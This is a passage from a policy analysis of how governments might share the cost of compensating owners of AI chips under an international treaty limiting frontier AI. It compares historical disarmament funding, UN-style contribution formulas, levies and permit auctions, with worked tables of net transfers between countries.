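An AI chip is more like this uranium than like a missile, because it can also do useful work. A fund that bought small clusters could rent them out for permitted uses and recover some of the purchase price. But while diluted uranium is useless in a weapon unless somebody enriches it again, a purchased chip could still train a prohibited model if monitoring failed, so the fund would have to pay for inspections for as long as it kept the chips.

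### What Ukraine bargained for

Ukraine claimed ownership of the nuclear weapons on its territory after independence, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Because Ukraine, unlike Russia, would give up its whole arsenal, it bargained for more than help with dismantling.

In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia and receive nuclear fuel as compensation for the uranium in them. In the first ten months Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads, and Russia was to supply fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States helped cover the costs with a $60 million advance on its purchase of Russian uranium. In December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

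Ukraine had transferred all the warheads by 1996, and its power plants received the fuel. Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it annexed Crimea in 2014.

Nikitin and Woolf write that promises of Nunn–Lugar money also helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up their weapons. Ukraine eventually received $593 million for destroying missiles and related equipment, about 90 percent of the total for the three countries. Kazakhstan received $65 million and Belarus $3 million. These sums are a poor measure of each country's bargaining strength, because Ukraine had more missiles and the work there lasted much longer.

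The United States and Ukraine could not agree on how to destroy the motors from one type of Ukrainian missile, and for several years the United States stopped requesting money for the work. They later agreed that Ukraine would pay for a plant to wash out the solid fuel and the United States would buy the empty casings. This let Ukraine choose its own method and let the United States pay for a result it could easily check.

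### How other rich countries shared the cost

In June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks, the G8 countries created the Global Partnership to stop weapons and materials of mass destruction from spreading. The United States pledged $10 billion over ten years. The other members pledged up to $10 billion between them, including $2 billion that Russia promised to spend itself. The American pledge did not increase US spending, since the United States was already spending about $1 billion a year in Russia.

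The US State Department later put total funding since 2002 at $21 billion, slightly more than the original pledge. But Nikitin and Woolf cited that figure in 2014, when the partnership had grown to 27 members. If the total covers 12 years, funding was about $1.75 billion a year, compared with the $2 billion pledged. The total also does not show whether the other countries provided their half.

The partnership had no common account or formula for dividing costs. Each donor chose and paid for its own projects, and the group published an annual list of projects by donor. Germany, for example, led a European group that built a chemical weapons destruction plant at Gorny in Russia. Governments kept control of their money, but no one was obliged to fund a necessary project that no donor wanted. Recipients had to accept rules on audits, access, tax exemptions and liability similar to those in Russia's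 agreement with the United States. The donors considered these guarantees essential to persuading new countries to contribute.

### Possessor pays, with exceptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts instead from the rule that each member must pay to destroy its own chemical weapons and, normally, to have inspectors verify the work. This rule, often called "possessor pays", prevents a country from making its disarmament conditional on foreign money and avoids rewarding it for having built the weapons.

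Russia had declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stockpile, and said it could not afford to destroy them on time. It estimated the cost at $3.5 billion to $5 billion. The United States contributed about $1 billion, between a fifth and just under a third of that estimate, mostly for a plant at Shchuch'ye. Russia was supposed to provide another $750 million for infrastructure and operating costs there but had paid only $25 million by 2001. Congress stopped funding the plant's construction in 2000 but later granted a waiver.

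Foreign aid reduced Russia's costs without changing its legal obligation, whereas the Montreal Protocol links developing countries' obligations to the aid they receive. Russia missed its 2012 deadline and finished in 2017. The United States also missed its deadlines, so a lack of money was not the only cause of delay.

Donors made similar exceptions for other countries. The United States paid to destroy Albania's chemical weapons, and it helped to destroy Syria's stockpile outside the country after Syria joined the convention in 2013. A chip treaty could also make each government responsible for its own owners and give separate help to governments that could not pay. A fund for this help would be smaller than one that promised to cover every country's costs, but poorer countries would have no legal claim on it.

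### Why the Russian program ended

The main agreement for American aid to Russia dated from 1992. In 2006 the two governments extended it for seven years, according to the White House Office of the Press Secretary's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Agreement with Russia Extended* (2006). In 2012 the United States proposed another extension on mostly the same terms, but Russia indicated that October that it would let the agreement lapse. The agreement expired in June 2013.

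Russia could now pay for much of the work itself. Its officials did not want American contractors at sensitive military sites, and they thought it unfair that the United States offered no comparable access. Some American analysts thought Russia's request for more equal terms was reasonable. But the Defense Department's contracting rules required it to check how recipients used the equipment it provided, which limited what American negotiators could offer.

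Much of the work was also finished. Just before the old agreement expired, the two governments signed a narrower one that allowed some civilian nuclear security projects to continue. Russia's defense ministry did not take part, which ended American help with missiles and warheads. After Russia annexed Crimea, members of Congress tried to block money for what remained. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* reports that cooperation with Russia had nearly stopped.

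Political disputes also undid an agreement that put equal obligations on both countries. In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Formally Exit Landmark U.S. Plutonium Disposal Pact* (2025), Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and demanded an end to sanctions and a rollback of NATO's expansion before it would resume. The Duma voted in October 2025 to withdraw completely.

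### Which conditions made payment possible?

Russia's shortage of money mattered a great deal. It accepted intrusive aid when its economy was weak and rejected the same terms once it could pay for the work itself. But its finances improved as its relations with the United States worsened, so it is unclear from the timing which change mattered more. Poverty alone was also not enough to secure cooperation. Even in the 1990s, Russia kept Americans out of its military's biological research sites. An owner poor enough to accept these terms may also be unable to pay its own share of the cost, as Russia was at Mayak.

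The United States also felt directly threatened, because the Soviet missiles had been aimed at it. American taxpayers therefore benefited from their destruction even if no other country contributed. Congress was slower to pay for threats elsewhere. In 2002 Lugar proposed letting the Defense Department spend up to $50 million of the program's money outside the former Soviet Union. The House of Representatives objected, and a year later Congress allowed it only for short-term projects. Support for a broader program grew over the next few years. It doesn't follow that today's AI powers would feel similarly threatened by other countries' chips.

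Most of the weapons had little commercial value, which kept the price down. Russia and the United States had already agreed to reduce their missile forces under the 1991 START treaty, so Russia had no profitable use for the missiles it had to destroy. The United States could pay for their destruction without buying them or outbidding another customer. But Russia used the rocket fuel when it found a purpose for it, and it gave up the uranium only for close to the market price. For chips that could still earn money, an offer to cover only moving costs would probably meet more resistance than the missile program did.

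Differences in access best explain why some projects succeeded more than others. Christoff attributed the success of missile destruction to shared goals under START and relatively open access. The Energy Department made good progress at civilian and naval fuel sites, but much less in the weapons complex, where Russia kept most buildings closed to it. A consolidation treaty would already require inspectors to visit data centers, so a chip fund might not need separate access rights. It would still need an agreement that let it use the inspectors' findings to decide whom to pay.

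## How much would each country pay under different contribution formulas?

Under the UN scale of assessments, a $100 billion buy-out of AI chips would cost the United States $22 billion, China $20 billion and Japan $7 billion. About $72 billion would go to owners of chips in the United States, so other countries would pay those owners $50 billion. Any formula based on income would have a similar result, because the United States has about a quarter of the world's income but nearly three-quarters of its AI compute. A fund for chips outside the United States and China would cost only $18 billion, and even less if it excluded chips that American companies own abroad. These calculations are illustrative, since no published proposal appears to specify how states should divide the cost of compensating chip owners.

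### Six ways to divide a bill

Under every formula, each country pays a share s of the bill B, or s × B. If a country has a share h of the chips that the fund buys, the owners of those chips receive h × B. The country receives a net transfer of (h − s) × B, so it gains only if its share of the chips is larger than its share of the bill.

| Formula | A country's share of the bill | Who uses something similar | Principle |
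|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | Adjusted income ÷ all members' adjusted income, with a floor of 0.001% and a ceiling of 22% | The UN's regular budget | Ability to pay |
| World income | National income ÷ world income | The European Union, for most of its budget | Ability to pay |
| Chips held | Compute in the country ÷ world compute | The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which counts ships' tonnage | Responsibility |
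| Expected benefit | Population × value of protection per person ÷ the world total | The World Trade Organization (WTO), which counts trade | Benefit |
| US–Chinese split | s for the United States, 1 – s for China, nothing for others | Nobody yet; the MIRI draft agreement would start this way | Responsibility or bargaining power |
| Multilateral Fund rule | 22% for the United States, about 1.8 × the UN rate for other developed countries, nothing for developing countries | The Multilateral Fund | Ability to pay and responsibility |

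#### Income

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the current UN rates, which apply from 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts with each country's national income, averaged over three and six years, makes an allowance for debt, and then gives a discount to countries with below-average income per person. The discount is 0.8 × (1 – y/a), where y is the country's income per person and a is the world average. India's income per person is about a fifth of the average, so its discount is about 64 percent. This is the main reason India pays 1.1 percent of the UN budget although it has about 3.5 percent of world output.

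Every member pays at least 0.001 percent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent each. Only the United States reaches the 22 percent ceiling. Other members make up for the discounts and the ceiling, and much of that cost falls on China. China gets almost no discount because its income per person is now close to the world average, so it pays 20.0 percent of the total while producing about 17 percent of world output.

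These rates can change quickly. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's rose by 4.75 percentage points at the last revision, while Japan's fell by about one. On a $100 billion bill, that revision would have added $4.75 billion to China's share. A fund that collected money over several years would need to decide whether to fix the shares at the start or update them.

The UN charges the five permanent members of the Security Council about 19 percent more for peacekeeping than their regular rates, because they have a special responsibility for peace and to cover discounts for poorer members. In 2025 the United States' share of the peacekeeping budget was 26.2 percent and China's was 23.8 percent, according to the United Nations. The five members' combined share was almost 62 percent. A chip treaty could add a similar surcharge for the countries with the most advanced AI industries.

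#### Chips and benefits

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international bodies. It describes the IMO's charge by fleet tonnage and the WTO's charge by trade as ways of making members pay more when they benefit more. A fund could similarly charge countries by how much compute they hold, but this would be closer to making polluters pay, because chips are the source of the danger that a treaty would address.

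Negotiators would have to agree whether to charge countries per chip or per H100-equivalent. Because Chinese owners rely on weaker chips, a charge per chip would cost China almost twice as much. Negotiators would also have to deal with undeclared chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers had probably brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

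Benefit is harder to measure. A treaty against superintelligence is meant to protect people everywhere, so a simple formula would value every person's protection equally and divide the bill in proportion to population. If the value were proportional to income instead, each country would pay according to its share of world income. Governments also disagree about the danger. One that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent would see a hundredth of the benefit that another sees at 10 percent, and every government would have a reason to give a low estimate if its bill depended on it.

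#### A US–Chinese split

The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves the United States and China to decide how to divide its regular budget and does not propose an equal split. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so either country could block a division it disliked.

The two governments could justify very different splits. If they divided the bill in proportion to their UN contribution rates, the United States would pay 52%. It would pay 61% if they used shares of world income, and 88% if they used shares of compute.

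### A $100 billion buy-out shared by everyone

The example assumes a total cost of $100 billion, so each percentage point of the total is $1 billion. The full buy-out calculated earlier for the end of 2025 would cost five times as much.

The United States receives 72 percent of the money and China 10 percent, in line with their shares of compute. No source divides the other 18 percent, so the tables assume 5 percent for the EU, 2 percent for Japan, 2 percent for the six Gulf monarchies combined, 1 percent for India and 8 percent for everyone else. A chart from the bank MUFG put the EU below 5 percent. The shares for India and Japan are small because an Oxford analysis found at least five major AI data centers in India and four in Japan, as quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

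Income and population shares are rounded 2024 figures, with income measured at market exchange rates. The benefit row divides the bill by population. The Multilateral Fund row uses that fund's payers but, unlike the real fund, includes compensation for owners everywhere.

What each country would pay, in billions of dollars:

| Formula | United States | China | EU | Japan | Gulf states | India | Others |
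|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 25.3 |
| World income | 26.5 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 30.0 |
| Chips held | 72.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Expected benefit | 4.0 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 18.0 | 53.0 |
| Equal US–Chinese split | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multilateral Fund rule | 22.0 | 0 | 40.5 | 12.6 | 0 | 0 | 24.9 |
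| **Received by owners, under every formula** | 72.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Net transfer, in billions of dollars:

| Formula | United States | China | EU | Japan | Gulf states | India | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale | +50.0 | –10.0 | –17.2 | –4.9 | –0.4 | –0.1 | –17.3 |
| World income | +45.5 | –7.0 | –12.5 | –1.5 | 0 | –2.5 | –22.0 |
| Chips held | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
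| Expected benefit | +68.0 | –7.5 | –0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | –17.0 | –45.0 |
| Equal US–Chinese split | +22.0 | –40.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +8.0 |
| Multilateral Fund rule | +50.0 | +10.0 | –35.5 | –10.6 | +2.0 | +1.0 | –16.9 |

On the UN scale, the United States is the only net recipient in the table. Kenya, which pays 0.037 percent of the UN budget, would owe $37 million, of which about $27 million would go to owners of chips in the United States. According to the Oxford analysis, more than 150 countries have none of the data centers that advanced AI development needs. Most of these countries would pay into the fund and get little or nothing back. The floor would be hard on the smallest members. Tuvalu would owe $1 million, or about $100 for each of its roughly 10,000 people, while the United States would owe about $65 per person.

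The assumed shares of compute do not affect this result much. If the EU had 8 percent of the world's compute instead of 5, it would still lose about $14 billion on the UN scale.

If each country contributed in proportion to the chips it holds, there would be no net transfers between countries, because each would pay exactly what its own owners receive. An international fund would then be unnecessary, except perhaps to lend to governments that could not pay at once.

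Dividing the bill by population would be the most regressive choice. India would pay $18 billion, more than 30 times as large a share of its economy as the United States would pay.

Under an equal US–Chinese split, China would pay $50 billion and owners there would receive $10 billion, while the United States would gain a net $22 billion. Both countries would be net payers only if the American share were between 72 and 90 percent. Of the three splits described earlier, only the one based on compute falls in that range.

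The Multilateral Fund rule has an odd result when applied to chips. China and the Gulf states would pay nothing because they are Article 5 countries, while the EU would pay more than a third of the total and Japan would pay over $10 billion.

The UN scale is much less controversial for a small budget. Curl estimates that an international AI body that enforced standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. At $500 million, the United States would pay $110 million and Kenya $185,000. The treaty text on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would use a similar scale for its regular budget. This is a reasonable way to pay for inspectors but would be a bad way to pay for chips, and the payments would be hard to control. A conference in which every party has one vote would adopt the budget, while a 15-member council would set the minimum and maximum contributions. The United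 States and China would have two of the 15 seats, so they could be outvoted on the limits to their own payments.

### A fund for chips outside the United States and China

The transfers to American owners largely disappear if the United States and China each compensate the owners of chips on their own territory. The fund then covers only the remaining 18 percent of the chips, and its cost falls from $100 billion to $18 billion.

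The table shows net transfers. A country's contribution is the amount its owners receive minus its net transfer. On the UN scale, for example, the EU's owners receive $5 billion and its net transfer is $1 billion, so it contributes $4 billion.

| Billions of dollars | United States | China | EU | Japan | Gulf states | India | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received by owners | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
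| Net: UN scale | –4.0 | –3.6 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +3.4 |
| Net: world income | –4.8 | –3.1 | +1.9 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| Net: chips held | –13.0 | –1.8 | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +6.6 |
| Net: expected benefit | –0.7 | –3.2 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +1.9 | –2.2 | –1.5 |
| Net: equal US–Chinese split | –9.0 | –9.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +8.0 |
| Net: Multilateral Fund rule | –4.0 | 0 | –2.3 | –0.3 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +3.5 |

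On the UN scale, the United States and China would now pay a total of $7.6 billion for chips in other countries. The remaining $10.4 billion would come from countries whose chip owners receive money. Most of what the EU and Japan paid would go back to their own chip owners, so it might be simpler for them to compensate those owners themselves, too.

The choice of formula matters more to the United States than to any other country. Its contribution ranges from $0.7 billion, if countries pay by population, to $13 billion, if they pay by chips held. China would pay less by chips held than under any other formula that charges it. If owners did not declare the 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, China's share of the world's declared compute would fall from 10 to about 7 percent, and its bill from $1.8 billion to about $1.3 billion. In the fund for all chips, China would not have this incentive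 to leave chips undeclared, because undeclared chips would also earn no compensation.

The Gulf states gain under every formula, although they are rich. Their gain could grow because they plan to build many data centers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of where AI compute will be, lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, about a third of the nearly 24 gigawatts it counts in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe. If the Gulf states had 4 percent of the world's compute by the time of a treaty, up from the assumed 2 percent, the owners of that compute would receive about $4 billion, and Gulf governments would pay about $0.5 billion on the UN scale.

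The fund's members would also have to decide what to do if a large payer stayed out. The United States has never joined the UN's biodiversity treaty, whose members use the UN scale with a 22 percent ceiling. As a result, the members whose rates are visible in the contribution table of the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), such as Algeria and Albania, have shares about 1.3 times their UN rates. If the United States refused to contribute to an $18 billion chip fund with the same rule, Japan would pay about $1.6 billion instead of $1.2 billion.

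### Excluding American-owned chips abroad

A fund for chips abroad would still send money to American companies. The calculation below assumes that they own all the chips in the United States and, as before, half of the compute outside the United States and China. It also assumes that contributions follow the UN scale.

| What the fund covers | Total bill | US government pays | American companies receive | American net |
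|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | $100 billion | $22.0 billion | $81.0 billion | +$59.0 billion |
| Chips outside the United States and China | $18 billion | $4.0 billion | $9.0 billion | +$5.0 billion |
| The same, without American-owned chips | $9 billion | $2.0 billion | 0 | –$2.0 billion |

If payments are counted by the nationality of the chips' owners, the United States would gain $5 billion from a fund that appeared to help other countries. If the United States and China split the contributions equally, the American government and American companies together would break even. China would pay $9 billion and receive nothing, and non-American owners abroad would receive $9 billion in total. On the UN scale, the United States would be a net payer only if the fund excluded American-owned chips.

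American companies may own more than half of the compute abroad. According to the ITU report, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. That figure includes data centers in the United States and China and omits companies that run AI on their own chips, so it does not show who owns the compute abroad. If American companies owned 80 percent of it, they would receive $14.4 billion from the $18 billion fund, and excluding them would reduce the bill to $3.6 billion.

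The exclusion would only shift the cost to someone else. If Malaysia seized an American company's chips to comply with the treaty, the company could ask Malaysia to pay for them, perhaps under an investment treaty that protects foreign owners. To prevent that, the United States would have to compensate its companies for chips abroad or get them to waive such claims. The Multilateral Fund already reduces its grants in proportion to foreign ownership, but those grants go to factories that usually have one identifiable owner. Foreign ownership would be harder to determine for data centers, because they are often joint ventures and a company could set up a local subsidiary to collect the money.

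### Assessed and voluntary contributions

Members must pay assessed contributions, at least in theory, while voluntary contributions depend on each donor's goodwill. Curl found that more than 75 percent of the World Health Organization's budget is voluntary, as is 95 percent of the International Organization for Migration's 2024 budget. The 20 bodies in the review range in annual cost from $10 million for the UN's climate science panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station. Even the $18 billion fund would need six times the space station's annual cost.

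Curl recommends that an AI organization be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped. A chip fund's core work would be paying owners who had already given up their chips, so those payments should not depend on voluntary contributions. Donors could still pay for extras, such as cloud computing for universities in countries without a data center. Earmarked gifts would need limits, since a donor might refuse to pay owners in a country it had sanctioned. Curl cites the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, who proposed capping the share of a program that any one donor can finance.

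Countries can also fail to pay assessed contributions. The United States moved to cancel about $2 billion of assessed and voluntary funding for the UN in 2025, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that supports the UN. Peacekeeping operations had to cut their budget by 15 percent and their troops by a quarter. If the United States withheld its share of an $18 billion fund that used the UN scale, owners would receive 78 cents for each dollar they were promised, unless other countries paid more.

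International bodies usually penalize members that don't pay by withholding something. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, and the ITU stops technical assistance to members that do not pay. A chip treaty would have a much stronger sanction, because it could deny members the permission they would need to buy or move AI chips. Under the MIRI draft agreement, however, the United States and China could each veto that sanction against themselves.

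Countries in financial trouble would need some flexibility. When Greece could not afford its fees to the physics laboratory CERN in 2011, CERN temporarily suspended them and let Greece stay a member. A chip fund could do the same for small payers at little cost, but not for a country that owed a fifth of the bill.

### A levy on companies

A levy would move the cost from taxpayers to the companies that build and use AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. A one-time levy of 10 percent on that worldwide spending would raise nearly $100 billion, and a levy of 1.8 percent would raise $18 billion. Buying out small clusters everywhere would have cost about $16 billion at the end of 2025, which a 1.6 percent levy would cover.

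About two-thirds of this levy would fall on the big American companies. That is close to the American share of the chips, so even in a full buy-out the United States would gain only about $5 billion per $100 billion, compared with $50 billion under the UN scale. The levy would work much like a charge on chips held. In the smaller fund, it would make large cloud companies pay for the losses of universities and startups.

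Other versions would put even more of the cost on American companies. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so a flat tax on the AI revenue of those eight companies would raise about 91 percent of its money from the two American ones. A levy on chip makers would be simple to collect because there are so few, but it would raise little from China's industry, since Huawei will probably produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

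International funds can already collect money from companies. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay people harmed by oil spills from tankers, charge companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Member governments accepted this charge by treaty and report which companies owe it. A chip levy would need a similar agreement or new tax laws in each country.

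The main weakness of a levy on new chips or data centers is that a consolidation treaty might stop most of the purchases it would tax, since few companies would build a frontier data center if training frontier models were illegal. A levy could instead apply to chip use. The MIRI draft agreement would already require continuous verification of how much operators use their chips, so inspectors could provide the data for the levy.

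If 20 million H100-equivalents ran half the time, they would provide about 88 billion hours of computing a year, so each cent charged per hour would raise about $0.9 billion a year. A fund that borrowed $18 billion at 4 percent interest could repay it over five years by charging about 4.6 cents per hour. This repayment plan would fail if inspectors could not verify how the chips were used and made operators switch them off.

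Inspection fees would raise too little to matter. Curl calculates that charging 45 AI companies around $200,000 each for audits would bring in about $10 million a year. That might help pay for staff, but raising $18 billion at that rate would take 1,800 years.

### Auctioning compute permits

If a treaty limited the number of chips that companies could buy, governments could sell the right to buy them. Many governments already auction limited resources, such as radio frequencies or permits to emit carbon dioxide. The MIRI draft agreement would let the Executive Council limit production to the replacement of old chips and a modest expansion, although Scher and colleagues do not suggest an auction.

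Suppose the Council let companies replace a fifth of the end-2025 stock each year, or 4 million H100-equivalents. Permits sold at $5,000 per H100-equivalent would raise $20 billion a year, enough to cover the $18 billion fund in the first year. Nobody knows what the price would be. It would depend on how far demand exceeded the cap, and the ban on large training runs would reduce demand.

A high permit price would also make the buy-out more expensive. An H100-equivalent bought for $31,250 would cost $36,250 with the permit, or 16 percent more, and owners of existing chips would probably expect a similar increase. Paying it would raise the bill from $18 billion to about $21 billion. Governments could avoid this by fixing compensation at pre-treaty prices, though owners would object that they were getting less than market value.

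Selling permits for training would raise less. Under the draft, the largest permitted training run would use 100 H100-equivalents for 117 days, or about 281,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $1 million. Even if companies paid another $1 million for each permit, 1,000 runs a year would raise only $1 billion.

Governments would also have to decide who receives the auction revenue. If each government kept what it raised, the United States would collect most of the money and the fund would still need contributions. If the money went directly to the fund, the main payers would still be American cloud companies, which buy most of the world's AI chips. In open bidding, these companies could outbid universities and poorer countries for the chips the treaty allowed, so the Council might have to reserve some permits for smaller buyers and accept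 lower revenue.

Levies and auctions would also bring in most of their money after the treaty took effect, but owners of small clusters would have to give up their chips within 120 days, or two years under the slower timetable. The fund would have to borrow to pay them on time. Lenders would want governments to guarantee the loans in case revenue fell short, so governments would still carry the risk and need a formula for dividing it.

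## Would richer AI powers pay for other countries' chips?

The United States and China might pay for small clusters in other countries, which would have cost about $2.8 billion to buy out at the end of 2025. They are much less likely to pay for each other's chips, and other countries are very unlikely to compensate American owners. No government appears to have said whether it would pay for foreign chips, so these judgments rest on economic theory, an earlier security deal with North Korea, and what governments said and did in 2026.

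### When paying a country to join helps both sides

In economics, a side payment is a transfer that makes joining a treaty worthwhile. Suppose joining would cost a country an amount C. Its government values the extra safety from consolidating its chips at R, and the other members value it at P. The country will join for any payment of at least C – R, and the others will pay at most P. A deal is therefore possible only if P + R is at least C.

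For example, a country might lose $3 billion by consolidating its chips and value the extra safety at $1 billion, while the other members value it at $5 billion. Any payment between $2 billion and $5 billion would then leave both sides better off. At $3 billion, the country gains $1 billion and the others gain $2 billion. If the country valued the safety at $3.5 billion, it would join without payment. If instead the others valued it at only $1.5 billion, no payment could leave both sides better off.

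This treats the payers as a single country. If they are ten countries, each gaining $0.5 billion of protection, they might agree to pay $0.3 billion each. A country that broke the agreement would keep its protection as long as the other nine paid, because their $2.7 billion would be enough. All ten face the same temptation, and no world government can make them pay.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), the economist Scott Barrett concludes that when countries have to enforce a treaty themselves, payments alone barely change how much cooperation it can sustain. He argues that payments under the Montreal Protocol mainly shifted the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor countries.

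Having only two large payers would make this easier. If the United States and China each gained $2.5 billion in the example, either could pay the whole $2 billion and still be $500 million better off, though each would prefer that the other pay.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, are more optimistic about payments. They show that members can use their gains from cooperation to pay more countries to join, but only with some form of commitment, because otherwise a member could leave and still enjoy the protection that the others had bought. Petrakis and Xepapadeas, in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, work out when a group of more concerned countries that can commit to cooperating could pay less concerned ones to join. This is relevant to chips because governments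 differ at least as much in their fear of superintelligence as in their concern for the environment.

Payments can also deter countries that would otherwise have joined. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, modeled a pollution treaty whose members could pay outsiders to cut emissions. In the model, countries that stay out also face penalties, such as a damaged reputation or exclusion from trade agreements, which grow as more countries sign. In their example with 100 countries, 54 sign if the treaty rules out payments but only three if it allows them, because outsiders can expect the members to pay for their cuts. Total cuts are also smaller with payments. When the ideal cut is 60 percent, countries achieve about 18 percent without payments and 2 percent with them.

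The effect of payments depends heavily on the number of countries. With eight or fewer, all sign with or without payments. With ten, nine sign without payments and six with them. AI is closer to the small cases, since the United States and China have about 82 percent of AI compute, but small clusters are probably spread across many countries. A chip fund would also pay only members, while the treaty in the model pays countries that stay outside. Hoel and Schneider advise caution in drawing policy conclusions from the example.

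A country could still delay joining to get a larger payment. Suppose another country would also lose $3 billion by joining but values the safety at $4 billion. It would join without payment and gain $1 billion. If it learned that reluctant countries were getting $2 billion, it could pretend to be reluctant and gain $3 billion. Ten such countries would add $20 billion to the bill without making anyone safer.

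### Who might pay whom

The table is based on the end-2025 estimates and the assumption that each country's share of small clusters equals its share of total compute. The third row shows the net transfer if every country contributed on the UN scale.

| Who pays | Where the owners' chips are | Small clusters only | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | $1.6 billion | $50 billion |
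| United States and China | All other countries | $2.8 billion | $90 billion |
| All other countries | United States | $7.8 billion | $250 billion |
| Each government | Its own territory | $11.2 billion in the United States, $1.6 billion in China, $2.8 billion elsewhere | $360 billion, $50 billion and $90 billion |

#### The United States paying for Chinese chips

An American government that feared a Chinese superintelligence would benefit directly from this purchase. Even $50 billion is less than a tenth of what the biggest American technology companies are expected to spend on data centers in 2026. Congress has also paid a rival to disarm before, through the Nunn–Lugar program.

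But Russia was short of money then, and it had little use for the missiles it was destroying. China can afford to compensate its own chip owners, and their chips are in demand. Its government would have to let an American-funded program check what happened to the chips, an arrangement that Russia ended once it could pay for the work itself. A buy-out would also achieve little if Chinese companies could replace the chips with new ones from domestic factories, so it would make sense only alongside limits on production.

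American policy in 2026 has gone in the opposite direction. In September President Trump rejected an AI executive's proposal to slow the development of frontier models, saying that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). The executive conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable. The United States also tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). A buy-out would pay some Chinese owners for chips smuggled in despite those restrictions, which would be very hard to defend in Congress.

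The US and China are at least talking about AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence, though not what they meant by it. They also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these reports mentions a limit on compute or a payment for chips.

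If the United States did want to offer China something, looser export controls on monitored chips would be easier than cash, because they would cost American taxpayers nothing and American chip makers would gain customers.

#### The United States and China paying for third countries' chips

A fund is most plausible if the two leading powers restrain their own companies, because each would then have a strong interest in preventing an unmonitored project elsewhere. Splitting the $2.8 billion for small clusters equally would cost each power $1.4 billion. MIRI's governance team recommends something similar in a post about countries outside its proposed agreement. It wants wealthier parties to help lower-income countries with technical assistance and a share of the costs, and it expects the United States and China to do much of the early monitoring, when monitoring is most expensive. The post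 does not mention paying chip owners.

Competition for influence over these countries might also make the two powers more generous. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September, Xi proposed a China-led network for open-source AI in developing economies. But this competition could prevent a joint fund, because each government would want credit for its own gifts and might suspect the other of using consolidation to draw countries into its own technology network.

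American companies may own half of these chips, which makes US funding harder to secure. On 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centers abroad, arguing that China would take the data centers (Daly and Cooper 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. A government that wants to penalize these companies for building abroad is unlikely to compensate them for what they built, although it might welcome a treaty that brought their chips home.

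Third countries may not want to sell their chips. The Carnegie Endowment argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A government that accepted this argument would see a domestic data center as a source of geopolitical power, and the price of the chips would not make up for losing it.

#### Other countries paying American owners

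There is a serious argument for other countries to pay the United States, which would give up more than any of them under a treaty that would protect everyone. Without American participation, a treaty would leave nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute unmonitored. The cost is also small next to the possible benefit. World output outside the United States is about $80 trillion a year, so a net transfer of $250 billion would be a one-time payment of about 0.3 percent of one year's output.

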